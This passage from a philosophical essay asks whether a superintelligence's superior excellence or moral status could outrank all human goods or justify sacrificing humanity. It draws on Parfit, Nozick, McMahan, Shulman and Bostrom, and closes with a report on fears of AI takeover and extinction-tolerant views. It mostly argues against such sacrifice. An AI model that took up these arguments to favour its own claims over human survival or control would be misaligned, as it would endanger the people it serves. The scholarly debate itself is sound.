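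Human lives contain both excellence and comfort, so the argument must also show that the machine's excellence is better than the two combined. Suppose a thousand units of human excellence are better than any amount of comfort. By Independence, replacing all of humanity's comforts with another thousand units of excellence would not make the human world worse. If the machine's excellence is better than *any* amount of human excellence, it is better than this larger amount and therefore, by transitivity, better than everything humanity has. Without Independence, someone could hold that the machine outranks human excellence and human comfort separately but not the combination.

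(This reasoning covers the loss of good things. If humanity's end would involve great suffering, the argument also needs the claim that enough excellence can make up for agony.)

The argument then depends heavily on the second premise, which requires superhuman excellence to differ from ours in kind and not only in degree. Someone who thinks the best human goods already belong to the highest kind can accept Parfit's view of Mozart and muzak but reject the argument at this step.

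A single superintelligence would outrank all humans if its excellence is strongly superior to ours. If its excellence is only weakly superior, and it takes a thousand units to outrank us, the number of superintelligences needed depends on what we count as a unit. If a unit is a year of superhuman understanding, one mind running at a thousand times human speed could reach that total in a calendar year, but if a unit is a whole life, it would take a thousand minds. People could make these by copying one mind, but Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Even if each copy is a new person, a thousand copies that all understand the same theorem may not be much more excellent than one.

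The claim about competition is stronger than it looks because superiority changes what counts as competing. Barta classifies utility monsters by how their gains change as they receive more. In one example, giants get twice as much nourishment from each pound of food as miniature humans, but both eventually have enough. The giants therefore have priority only for a while, and nobody has to go hungry if there is plenty of food.

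Suppose that a machine gains half as much from each extra power station as from the one before. If these gains are ordinary goods, then on the Total View humans should keep the remaining power stations once they would gain more from them than the machine would. But if the machine gains a strongly superior good, however small the amount, it should get even its hundredth power station. Humans would be safe only if the machine's gains stopped completely, or if humans used nothing that could increase those gains. So a perfectionist utility monster could take far more from humans than an ordinary one, even if its returns diminish rapidly.

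But if the machine could achieve everything it was capable of and leave enough for us, even a perfectionist who accepted all the claims about superiority would prefer a world with both the machine and us.

The final premise is that we have a duty to bring about the outcome that ranks highest. Simple utilitarians accept it. Shulman and Bostrom say that if everyone followed simple utilitarianism in a world that already had super-beneficiaries, we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. They don't endorse this conclusion, and they point out that many moral theories reject it. Someone can accept that an outcome would be better and still deny that anyone may sacrifice people to produce it.

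### Eight billion people and one machine

Some ways of adding up excellence also produce a monster of excellence without any premise about superiority. Suppose each of eight billion humans has excellence 10 and a single machine has excellence 1,000. The table compares a world with only the humans, a world with only the machine, and a world with both.

| Rule | Humans only | Machine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
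| Summing | 80 billion | 1,000 | 80,000,001,000 |
| Averaging | 10 | 1,000 | about 10.0000001 |
| Maximax | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mere existence | all human kinds | all machine kinds | all human and machine kinds |

On averaging and maximax, the machine alone is better than all the humans alone. This would still be true if it had 11 points instead of 1,000. Both rules also imply that one slightly better human being would outrank eight billion others. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt these rules, whatever they think about superintelligence.

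The last column shows how averaging and maximax differ. On averaging, adding eight billion people to the machine's world lowers the average from 1,000 to barely more than 10, so the world would be better without them, even if they used no resources. On maximax, adding them makes no difference, so their survival is neither good nor bad in itself, and they should give way as soon as the machine could use their resources to become more excellent.

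If we add up the scores, the humans are far ahead. A single machine would need a score above 80 billion to outrank them, which is eight billion times the excellence of a typical person. More than 80 million machines scoring 1,000 each would also outrank them, and Shulman and Bostrom's point about copying makes this easier to imagine than a single enormous score. But then a vast population, rather than a single monster, outranks humanity, just as Z outranks A.

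The result for a single machine reverses if superhuman excellence is a superior good, with its own component ranked ahead of human excellence. The machine alone then has a value of (1, 0) and the humans alone (0, 80 billion), so the machine's world is better however many humans there are. A world with both has a value of (1, 80 billion), which is better still. But if the machine could reach 1.001 by using everything the humans need, the resulting world, at (1.001, 0), would be better than any of these.

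The mere-existence rule favours a world with both kinds of excellence if both can exist. This protects people less than it might seem to, because a few thousand humans who kept every human art and every form of love alive would do as well on this rule as eight billion. If only one kind of excellence could survive, we would need another way to compare them, and the argument about superiority would return.

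The diminishing-value formula, on which *N* people count as 1,000 × *N*/(*N* + 1,000), oddly protects us from a single monster but not from a small group of them. Humanity's total is almost 10,000 and one machine's is 999. Ten machines would total about 9,901, still just short of humanity, but eleven would be ahead at about 10,880.

All these results use 10 as the excellence of every human, which is too low for the best people. If a few people reached 100, the sum and the average would hardly change, and the machine would still be ahead by 900 on maximax.

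### Rashdall's ranking of peoples

Philosophers have argued before that one group's higher goods outrank another group's lives. In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), Rashdall applied the idea of higher goods to whole peoples and ranked some above others. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite the passage as an early source for value superiority "with a racist twist".

Rashdall's general theory made this use of the idea especially dangerous. According to Skelton, he recognised four kinds of good, namely virtue, intellectual activity, affection and pleasure, and thought that acts are right or wrong according to whether they tend to promote the greatest quantity of good. He denied that an equal distribution is good in itself, though he did value the disposition to distribute things justly. A theory like this gives people little protection once someone has judged the goods in their lives to be of a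 lower order. (Rashdall was not consistent about superiority, since elsewhere in the book he allowed that enough of a lower good can outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one.)

Rashdall's racism doesn't refute the claim that some goods are superior. People everywhere love, think, make art and act well, so even if these goods outrank all others, it doesn't follow that one people outranks another. Someone who believes that Mozart is better than any amount of muzak can still reject Rashdall's ranking of peoples because it is false about human beings.

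The precedent is a stronger reason to doubt that we can confidently compare the excellence of very different lives. A British philosopher writing at the height of the empire was badly placed to judge what was valuable in the lives of distant peoples, and his conclusion flattered his own people. Anyone who claims that a machine's excellence is of a higher order than ours may understand its achievements even less. They would not necessarily share his bias, however, because they are ranking themselves below the machine, which flatters them only if they expect to own it or share in its power.

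Shulman and Bostrom write that before people claim a special privilege for humans over digital minds with equal or greater moral claims, we should ask whether that would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that some digital minds may differ from us in ways that justify different treatment. So the history of racism gives us reason to be suspicious of anyone who too quickly dismisses the good of another being, human or artificial, but it doesn't show whether humans or digital minds have more valuable lives.

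Even if Rashdall had been right that some people were incapable of the highest goods, few of us would think that others could take what those people needed to live. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities will never follow a proof or understand a symphony, and we don't conclude that they should give way to those who can. A defender of the argument could reply that this reaction concerns how we may treat people, not which outcome is better. If so, the reaction is strong evidence against a duty always to bring about the better outcome, but only weak evidence against the claims about superiority.

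## Whether superhuman excellence would be superior to the best human excellence

Parfit argued only for a gap in value between Mozart and muzak. The argument for letting a superintelligence have everything also depends on a gap between the best things in human life and the excellence of a far greater mind, which does not follow from the first.

Suppose we represent value with ordered pairs, in which any difference in the first number outweighs any difference in the second. One of Mozart's operas is worth (1, 0), and an hour of muzak is worth (0, 1), so the opera is better than any amount of muzak. A superintelligence might write an opera worth (1,000, 0), which is far better than any of Mozart's. But 1,001 operas as good as Mozart's would be better still, so the new opera isn't superior to Mozart's in the way that Mozart's are superior to muzak. For that, superhuman excellence would need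 its own number, ranked ahead of the other two. The new opera would then be worth (1, 0, 0) and each of Mozart's (0, 1, 0). Mozart's operas are superior to muzak in both versions, so someone who believes in that superiority needs a separate reason to believe that superhuman operas would be superior to Mozart's.

### Extending Parfit's series upwards

A good can be superior to one thing and inferior to another, which is one reason to take the second gap seriously. Crisp (1997), in a guide to Mill's *Utilitarianism*, argues that "higher" and "lower" are relative terms. He would prefer the taste of a certain café's cappuccino to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of that cappuccino. If he is right, ordinary life already contains one gap above another. However, Crisp could rank the cappuccino between the other two only because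 he had tried all three pleasures.

Parfit described a series of lives that runs from some of the earliest sentient animals, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun, up to human beings. He described a second series of people who stop developing at 12, at 11, and so on down to newborn babies, each living the best life possible for someone at that stage. He suggested that the best adult lives are not lexically better than those of people who stop at 12, which are not lexically better than those of people who stop at 11, and so on. But he claimed that the best adult lives are lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing as babies or young children. He could hold both views because he thought such lives were only imprecisely comparable.

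Both series end with adult human beings, but nothing in them implies that adults are the most developed beings possible. They are only the most developed beings anyone has met. We can extend the series, though Parfit did not, by imagining people who keep developing for twice as long as we do, then four times as long, until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond babies. If our best lives are lexically better than a baby's, theirs might seem to be lexically better than ours.

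This inference is weaker than it looks. Parfit's claim that adult lives are superior rests on a judgment about the two ends of his series, not on the series itself. He appealed to imprecision only to defend that judgment against the objection from small steps. Someone who believes in the second gap can answer the objection in the same way, but she still needs a judgment about the ends of the extended series, and she has no idea what life is like at its upper end.

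Parfit's remark that human development brings some "wholly new features" gives her a better argument. A newborn baby has no friendships, projects or moral beliefs, and further development might bring goods that adults lack just as completely. *Superhuman Moral Standing*, an essay by eschwitz, explores this possibility for moral standing, or how much a being's interests count. Sea turtles can perhaps feel pleasure and pain, but they cannot follow ethical norms and could never understand cryptocurrency. Some future being might likewise have a property that humans lack and cannot even conceive of. Someone who thinks moral standing depends on a single capacity can reply that no other property counts, but a pluralist, who thinks it depends on several, has no clear reason to assume that humans have them all.

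Pluralists about excellence are in the same position. Parfit's list of the best things ranges from art to bringing up children well, and it is so varied that it may well be incomplete. But a new item could rank with the others instead of above them.

### A deeper proof and an imperceptible art

Two imaginary achievements can help test the arguments against the second gap. One is a superintelligence's deeper proof of a theorem that mathematicians have already proved by checking hundreds of cases. The new proof explains why the theorem is true and connects it to branches of mathematics that nobody had thought relevant. The other is an art made of changing magnetic fields, which the superintelligence perceives and finds beautiful. No human can perceive these works, and translating them into sound would destroy almost all their structure.

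According to a *threshold view*, love, understanding and beauty belong to the highest rank of goods once a life contains enough of them. Griffin's account of discontinuity comes close to this. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, he describes a very high level of wellbeing as one that makes possible satisfying personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, the appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something. The threshold view adds that nothing could outrank this level, whereas Griffin did not say whether anything could.

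This view handles the example of the proof well. Mathematicians who follow the human proof already have real understanding, and the deeper proof gives more. The deeper understanding might be much better, but enough ordinary mathematical understanding would match it in value.

The magnetic art is harder for the threshold view to handle. A defender can say that this art shares a rank with Mozart's music because both are beautiful. But Mozart and muzak are both pleasant to hear, and nobody who believes that Mozart is superior thinks they share a rank for that reason. The defender has to explain why shared beauty puts two goods in the same rank when shared pleasantness doesn't. Perhaps beauty, unlike mere pleasantness, can give a life meaning. That is a reasonable answer, but a superintelligence might think that human music gives life about as much meaning as a rattle does.

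Common beliefs about equality give some support to the threshold view. As eschwitz points out, we don't give extra weight to the interests of people who feel more joy and suffering than others, or who are more rational. Everyone may have full moral standing because everyone is above some threshold, in which case a superhuman being might be our equal too. But eschwitz allows that having vastly more of a capacity could amount to a difference in kind. And people who believe in equal standing still think some symphonies are much better than others.

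On the threshold view, Parfit also loses part of what he wanted. If ordinary love and modest beauty have the same rank as Mozart's music, enough of them can make up for losing Mozart. They could not make up for that loss in a world of muzak and potatoes, because they would no longer exist there.

A *ceiling* on excellence could block the second gap in another way, even if the ceiling is far above the human level. Suppose that the best human lives contain 95 units of excellence, and that no possible life could contain more than 1,000. If we add up excellence across lives, eleven of the best human lives are worth 1,045 units and outrank any superintelligence.

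A ceiling on the *combined* excellence of all human lives, however, would create the second gap instead of blocking it. If that total could never exceed 500, perhaps because human works repeat one another, a single superintelligence worth 1,000 would outrank any number of humans.

McTaggart's theory of value has this structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he held that some amount of love is better than any amount of any other good, because the value of other goods approaches a limit and the value of love does not. To use a similar theory against the second gap, one would have to limit the value of love as well.

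(McTaggart's view of love sits awkwardly with his claim about oysters. As Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, reports, McTaggart thought that a long enough oyster-like life would become a million times better than the best human life, which in his example lasts a million years. Both claims can be true only if the amount of love that outranks every pleasure is worth more than a million such human lives.)

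A ceiling is plausible for the proof, because once someone fully understands why a theorem is true, there may be nothing left to understand about it. But there are always more theorems, so this would not limit the total value of mathematical understanding. For the magnetic art, nobody knows where a ceiling would be, or even how close Mozart came to any ceiling for music. Anyone who shares Parfit's objections to ceilings on the value of good lives will probably find a ceiling here hard to accept too.

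Superhuman excellence may instead differ from the best human excellence only in degree. Mathematicians have always replaced clumsy proofs with more illuminating ones, and nobody thinks that one new proof is worth more than any number of old ones. Crisp points out that someone can care about the quality of a pleasure without believing in gaps. Haydn's life might be two, three or many thousands of times as good as the oyster's. Similarly, the superintelligence's proof might be worth a thousand of ours.

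It is less clear that the magnetic art is just more of the same, since no human art resembles it. But a new kind of art is not superior just because it is new. Button reports in *The Richness of Human Experience* that someone in the audience at Kraut's lecture asked whether a deaf person, who can't hear a symphony, is unable to reach the same level of wellbeing as a person who can. Surely a deaf person can reach it. Their life can be full of poetry, friendship and science, and it would be absurd to say that access to symphonies puts other people's lives in a higher rank. If missing out on music doesn't put a life in a lower rank, missing out on magnetic art doesn't either, unless that art is special in some way besides being new.

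A believer in the second gap might say that the magnetic art is superior to human art because it is so much more complex. In reply to Kraut, Hurka compared a human life to an opera and an oyster's life to a song on a tin whistle. But complexity comes in degrees, so if a big enough increase in it makes an opera superior to any number of tin whistle songs, an equally big increase could make the magnetic art superior to any number of operas. Perhaps, though, the opera is superior because it can express things that a tin whistle song can't, such as the Countess's forgiveness at the end of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Then the magnetic art would be superior only if it contained something important that human art completely lacks.

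So the case for a second gap depends on why Mozart is superior to muzak, but people who believe in this superiority often leave it unexplained. Kraut thinks the superiority of human goods over an oyster's needs no explanation, because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident.

### Judges who know both goods

Mill also relied on experience, since he left the ranking of two pleasures to people who had experienced both. Crisp stresses that these judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is higher but doesn't make it higher, and that the judges can be mistaken. He adds that a competent judge must have enjoyed both pleasures in the right way. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds her of a beautiful lecturer, without understanding a word, cannot judge the pleasures of philosophy.

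No human could qualify as a judge of the magnetic art. The case of the proof is less clear, since a mathematician might be able to check every line. But if she could not grasp how the whole proof fitted together, she would be in much the same position as the reader of Hegel. Kraut can rank human goods above an oyster's because he knows both a mildly pleasant taste and some of the great goods of human life. He thinks adults can compare childhood with adulthood for a similar reason. Neither comparison helps us rank goods that no human has experienced.

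A superintelligence might be better able than we are to compare human and superhuman excellence. Suppose it began as a digital mind much like a human musician's, loved Mozart for forty years, and then gained the ability to perceive magnetic fields and appreciate art made with them. If it told us that it would not give up this new art for any amount of Mozart, we would have some evidence that superhuman excellence is lexically superior to the best human excellence.

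We could still doubt the enlarged mind's verdict. One of Mill's critics objected that a philosopher who is only a half-hearted sensualist can't judge the attractions of debauchery. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows can appreciate physical pleasures. But Mozart might now bore the enlarged mind, as nursery rhymes bore most adults, and it would then be comparing the new art with a memory. It would be a more reliable judge if it could return to its earlier state, enjoy Mozart as before, and still choose to be enlarged again. We would also have to allow for bias if its verdict determined how many power stations it received.

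Even an impartial preference might not be strong enough. In *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, Beaumont (2021) uses the name "Lexical Interpretation" for the view that Mill thought higher pleasures strongly superior to lower ones, but doubts that Mill's famous passage supports this reading on its own. In any case, a judge can prefer an hour of magnetic art to a thousand years of Mozart without preferring it to *every* amount of Mozart. The judge would also be comparing experiences within its own life, whereas the argument about humanity requires a comparison with the excellence in billions of other people's lives.

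Still, the absence of qualified human judges does not count against the second gap, between the best human excellence and superhuman excellence. Haydn's life was better than an oyster's, even though no oyster could have judged that it was.

### A different offer from the angel

In Crisp's example, the oyster's pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and many people would choose Haydn's life no matter how long the angel made the oyster's. Suppose the angel instead offers the soul a choice between seventy-seven years as a superintelligence and a life like Haydn's for as long as it wants, with new music to write, new friends in every century and no boredom. Few people will feel as confident about this choice, and some would take the endless life of Haydn.

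Their hesitation might mean that there is no second gap. But we might hesitate even if there were one, because we know what the oyster's life lacks but not what Haydn's life lacks compared with the superintelligence's.

Kraut considers four explanations for why people reject the oyster's life. One is that an oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so the goods it has at different times never add up to more good over time. Human beings do have such a conception, so on this explanation there is no reason to think that centuries of Haydn's life would fail to add up.

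Kraut also considers the possibility that the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a while, or that each extra day adds less, so that the total never exceeds some limit. If human goods also had a limit, a similar gap could arise between them and superhuman goods. Kraut claims only that human goods would do better than the oyster's pleasures over a normal human lifespan, which leaves open whether the goods of someone who lived like Haydn for a million years would reach a limit.

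He favours the explanation that human goods belong to a higher order than the oyster's pleasure. He compares this to how a student who writes many C papers is a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers. There could be a still higher order of goods, just as a school could introduce a grade above A, but the comparison gives no reason to think there is one. Our intuitions about oysters therefore give the second gap little support, since they are just as strong if we explain them in ways that don't extend to it.

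### What follows about animals

Anyone who rejects the second gap, between superhuman and human excellence, must ask whether the same reasons undermine the gap between human beings and other animals. If a superintelligence's knowledge is only more of what we have, ours may be only more of what a crow has. A human life might then be worth thousands or millions of times as much as a lizard's, but enough lizards basking in the sun would be better than all of humanity. Parfit thought this conclusion repugnant. Accepting it is consistent, but it avoids ranking superhuman excellence above any amount of ours by giving up the claim that the best things in life outrank any amount of slight pleasure.

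If our ignorance prevents us from ranking superhuman goods above ours, because nobody has experienced both, then it should also make us hesitate to rank our goods above those of a bat or a whale. Kraut can say that he knows something like an oyster's pleasure, since people have mild pleasures too, but he can't say the same about what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes or what whales experience when they hear one another sing.

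Someone who holds a threshold view can keep humans above lizards, but has to decide how much love or understanding is enough. Dogs also befriend and play, as eschwitz notes, though perhaps less richly than we do. A threshold that requires some understanding of what makes life worthwhile would exclude dogs, but also small children, whose love for their parents would then rank with the lesser goods. A lower threshold avoids this and seems easier to accept. But if a dog's devotion counts as love of the highest rank, then for any number of humans, some number of devoted dogs would be better.

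## Whether a better outcome would justify sacrificing people

Suppose that superhuman excellence does outrank everything in human life, so that a world containing only a superintelligence would be better than ours. The argument for letting the superintelligence have everything still needs its last premise, that we ought to bring about the better outcome. People often confuse three claims here:

- One outcome is better than another.
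- One being has a higher moral status than another, so that its interests count for more, or it takes more to justify harming it.
- Someone may sacrifice others for the sake of that outcome or that being.

A surgeon could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. Other things being equal, it is better if one person dies than if five do. But the patients have no higher status than the visitor, and almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for the surgeon to kill him.

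A being could also have a higher status than humans without it being permissible to kill a human to save it. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that we may kill an innocent person only if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. If supra-persons had a higher status, saving 900 of them might be enough, but it would still be wrong to kill a human to save just one.

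A being can have priority without having a higher moral status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) discusses the philosopher David DeGrazia's view that all sentient beings have the same status, but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. Someone who holds this view can rescue a human before a dog without believing that humans have a higher status.

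### Parfit's two views about Alpha and Y

In Parfit's world Alpha, *N* people live at level 200 and a million times as many live at level 1. In world Y, the same total number of people all live at level 2. Parfit thought Y was worse, but left open which world we should choose. He described one view on which we ought to bring about Alpha because it is better. On another, which we can call the *equal-shares view*, we ought to bring about Y, even though it is worse, because the same number of people would have more welfare in total, distributed more equally.

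Parfit thought both views were more plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. He suggested that the equal-shares view might attract people who believe both that we should always do what makes things go best and that, for the same number of people, a greater and more equal sum is always better. They could give up the second belief more easily if they could still say that we ought to choose Y. They would then no longer be pure consequentialists, since they would sometimes tell people to make things go worse.

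The equal-shares view has an odd consequence when world A, with only *N* people at level 100, is also available. The argument from equal shares does not apply to A, because A has a different number of people from the other two worlds. If the choice is between A and Alpha, the view gives no reason to reject Alpha, which is better. But Parfit says that on this view, someone who can choose among all three worlds ought to choose A. Adding Y therefore changes the right choice from Alpha to A, even though nobody should choose Y. This makes some sense if Alpha is objectionable only when its worst-off people could have had more.

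Parfit did not apply either view to superintelligence. If someone were deciding whether eight billion humans or one superintelligence would ever exist, the equal-shares view would not be a reason to choose the humans. The two populations differ in size, as A and Y do, and between A and Y Parfit favoured the smaller population with the higher quality of life.

The result changes if the humans and the superintelligence already exist. Suppose that if the superintelligence takes almost everything, it will have a welfare of 1,000 and each of the eight billion humans a welfare of 1, for a total of just over eight billion. If they share, each will have a welfare of 50, for a total of about 400 billion. A perfectionist might still think the first outcome better because the superintelligence achieves more. But both outcomes contain the same individuals, and sharing gives them more total welfare, distributed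 more equally, so on the equal-shares view they ought to share. This defence works against a monster of excellence, which doesn't need extraordinary welfare, but it would fail against Nozick's original monster, which gains more welfare than everyone else loses.

If we count everyone who ever lives, the equal-shares view can also protect people from being killed, since killing them shortens their lives but does not reduce the number of people who have existed. It does much less for people who have not been born, because if humanity dies out, fewer people will ever exist and the argument from equal shares no longer applies. So the view might give living people a strong claim against a superintelligence without giving humanity any claim to continue existing.

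### Nozick's limits on what we may do to people

Nozick's own answer to his monster rests on rights, not on how welfare adds up. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He argued that each person has a separate life, and that there is no larger being who is compensated when one person loses and another gains. On this view, nobody may sacrifice us to the monster, however much it would gain.

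People who think we should maximise the good ask why, if violating a person's rights is so bad, we may not violate one person's rights to stop others from violating the same rights of five people. Nozick distinguished respecting rights from minimising violations, and argued that minimising violations would still let us use one person as a means. A maximiser can reply that each of the five victims matters just as much as the one.

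McMahan rejects absolute limits for a different reason. If torture is absolutely wrong, there must be some treatment that just counts as torture and another, only trivially less bad for the victim, that just fails to count. We could then use the second treatment to prevent a catastrophe, but we could not use the first even to prevent a far worse one. McMahan thinks this is arbitrary. In his view, most people actually believe that it can be permissible to sacrifice an innocent person, but only in extreme circumstances. (Nozick left open whether his own constraints could give way to avert a moral catastrophe.)

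If it is sometimes permissible to sacrifice people, a maximiser will ask whether superhuman excellence could justify doing so. But the usual exceptions are for preventing much greater harm to many other people. Few of us think it would have been permissible to kill an innocent person so that Mozart could finish his *Requiem*, even if we think the world is worse without the parts he never wrote. If only preventing great harm can justify killing, a superintelligence's discoveries cannot, however valuable they are.

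But limits on killing do not guarantee people enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that even people who reject utilitarianism may have to face utility monsters, because such beings could have stronger claims to public aid and natural resources. If a government pays everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income and the minds multiply rapidly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead funds whatever provides the most benefit, it may choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans and change property laws.

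Humans might starve under this system without anybody violating their right not to be killed. Shulman and Bostrom think that to prevent this, we would need to favour humans over digital minds with equal status and greater need, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. They argue that such restrictions may be defensible because we would probably accept them for ourselves if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

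### Whether a being could rank above persons

Nozick also wondered whether the constraints that stop people from sacrificing one another would protect them from being sacrificed for higher beings. He imagined a middle rank of beings who may be sacrificed for their superiors but not for their equals, and suggested that humans might belong to it.

Philosophers usually say that adult humans have *full moral status*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, this standardly involves a very stringent presumption against treatment such as destroying a being or experimenting on it. On a threshold view, every being with enough of the relevant capacities has this status equally. Allen Buchanan, whom McMahan quotes, argues that someone better at practical reasoning, or at giving and demanding justifications, would be an enhanced person rather than a being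 of a higher kind, because people already differ in these abilities without differing in status.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* points out that equal status does not always mean equal weight in practice. Utilitarians may give mice and humans equal standing in principle but still favour humans, whose possible experiences are richer. They could favour a superintelligence over humans for the same reason.

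On a graded view, moral status rises with capacity. McMahan knows of nobody who thinks it rises in exact proportion, and he suspects Buchanan is right that beings who merely have our capacities to a greater degree would not have a higher status. But he suggests there could be a second threshold above ours. Self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as evolution improved simpler capacities found in animals. Further improvement might produce capacities we lack, and these might justify a higher status.

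McMahan suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have. But if this capacity is what gives persons their status and we lack it, our own status is in doubt too. Supra-persons might also experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that these examples prove nothing, but he finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that there is just one threshold, with all of us above it and all animals below.

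Even if there is a second threshold, the higher status of supra-persons is not enough on its own to justify sacrificing humanity. If it takes 900 supra-persons to justify killing one human, and this ratio stays the same for larger numbers, it would take 7.2 trillion supra-persons to justify killing eight billion humans. A single superintelligence would be far too few. But these figures only illustrate McMahan's idea, and the number needed might be much smaller if the beings were far more advanced.

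In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, Clarke and Savulescu (2021) describe a runaway trolley that will kill a human unless we divert it onto a track where it will kill five sheep. Most people would divert it. If a superior being stood to us as we stand to sheep, it might think itself entitled to sacrifice five of us to save one of its own kind, to eat us, or to use us in harmful experiments. However, this reasoning depends partly on whether we treat animals as we should. McMahan thinks the extra pleasure people get from eating meat is too trivial to justify the suffering and killing. If he is right, a superior being could not justify eating us by pointing to what we do to cows.

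Clarke and Savulescu also argue that, when we are unsure about status, we should sometimes give the superior being the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a human and a cognitively superior "post-human" are about to die, and we can rescue only one. If they have equal status, rescuing either is permissible. If the post-human has a higher status, we ought to rescue it. So, other things being equal, rescuing the post-human cannot be wrong, whereas rescuing the human might be.

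This is at most a way to break ties. If we could rescue either two humans or the post-human, and all three had equal status, rescuing the post-human would probably be wrong. The argument is also about whom to rescue, so it does not follow that we may kill the human to save the post-human.

Equal status can be hard to apply to artificial beings, because it may be unclear how many there are. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It might deserve the consideration we owe to one person, to a hundred people, or to some number in between. If killing one person becomes permissible when it would save a thousand, a superintelligence in danger might be able to make it permissible to kill someone to save it, just by splitting itself into a thousand copies.

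### Whether we may create beings with stronger claims

If a being's arrival would make it permissible to sacrifice people who were previously safe, that might be a reason never to create it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a similar argument about "post-persons", enhanced beings with a higher status than ours. He thinks their existence would harm us by making it permissible to sacrifice us more often, for example in lethal medical experiments, and that we would probably get too little in return. As evidence, he points out that the arrival of human beings was bad for rhesus monkeys.

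Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that the monkeys are a poor guide to how we would fare among post-persons. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, but humans often mistreat monkeys. We should instead ask how monkeys would have fared if humans had always treated them as morality requires. If morality requires us to compensate animals for the harm we do them, the monkeys might not have been worse off.

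Douglas adds that creating post-persons could be justified even if we lost overall. He imagines a godlike observer of a world with all our animals but no people. Creating people would make life worse for the animals, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer would be wrong to create people. Similarly, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the harm to us.

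The observer in this example has nothing to lose, whereas humans deciding whether to create post-persons would be in the animals' position. We might be entitled to give our own survival more weight than a neutral observer would. The example is also about creating new beings and does not show that anyone may kill existing ones to make room for them.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, suggests that creating beings of higher status need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity to permissible harm, even if ordinary humans lose some of theirs. But the greater immunity of others may not console people who have become easier to sacrifice. Clarke and Savulescu report that the philosopher Ingmar Persson accuses Agar of bias towards humans, since post-persons would only be doing to us what morality allows. Agar replies that justice gives priority to the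 worst off, who would probably be the unenhanced humans.

### The charge that such reasoning endangers humanity

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, presents this way of thinking as a practical danger. It claims that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, and might therefore risk human extinction for the sake of an enormous population of blissful AIs. For example, if the public voted to keep AI under human control, utilitarians who thought this would deprive AIs of too much future wellbeing might be tempted to release systems capable of taking over.

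The essay mainly criticises the pursuit of wellbeing, not of excellence. It also discusses "accelerationists", who it says want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use, an aim closer to perfectionism. The essay reports that the computer scientist Rich Sutton said human extinction would be acceptable if humans really were preventing the universe from being as good as it could be. Even if he were right about the value of that universe, it would not follow that anyone may kill people to create it.

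There is only weak evidence that many people in the industry would act on such views. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. The essay also lists personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. But these ties don't show whether anyone would choose a better outcome over human survival, and the essay says that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

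The best reply is that someone can believe a world of digital minds would contain more wellbeing without believing that we may sacrifice humanity to create it. The essay quotes Shulman and Bostrom as saying that total wellbeing would be much greater in such a world, but this is a claim about outcomes. The policy they favour is a compromise in which digital minds might get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting it, and humans could still be extremely rich.

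AI Frontiers responds that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. The arithmetic supports this worry. If a future in which digital minds have everything is worth 1, the compromise is worth about 0.9999. Suppose that reaching neither future is worth nothing. A strict total utilitarian would then prefer a 90.1 per cent chance of the first future to a 90 per cent chance of the compromise, even though the first future leaves humanity with nothing.

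The compromise is therefore safe only if its supporters also have reasons other than maximising the total. Shulman and Bostrom give some, including that their moral theory may be mistaken and that people hold many different moral views. A limit on who may decide would help too. An engineer who was certain that AIs would govern better could still accept that she had no right to overturn a public vote by releasing them.

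AI Frontiers proposes "Eigenism" as an alternative to utilitarianism. On this theory, we should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely we are connected to them, as parents care more for their own children than for strangers. But Eigenism would not always favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds might become our advisers, colleagues and personal assistants, and that we could have closer ties to them than to people on the other side of the world. An Eigenist might then have more reason to protect her AI assistant than a distant stranger.

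## Whether superhuman excellence and human flourishing can exist together

A utility monster threatens people only if it needs something they also need. If there are enough resources for both Mozart's operas and a superintelligence's, nobody has to choose between them. The universe is very large, but its size removes the conflict only on some views about how the value of excellence grows with the resources devoted to it.

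### Three ways to divide the resources

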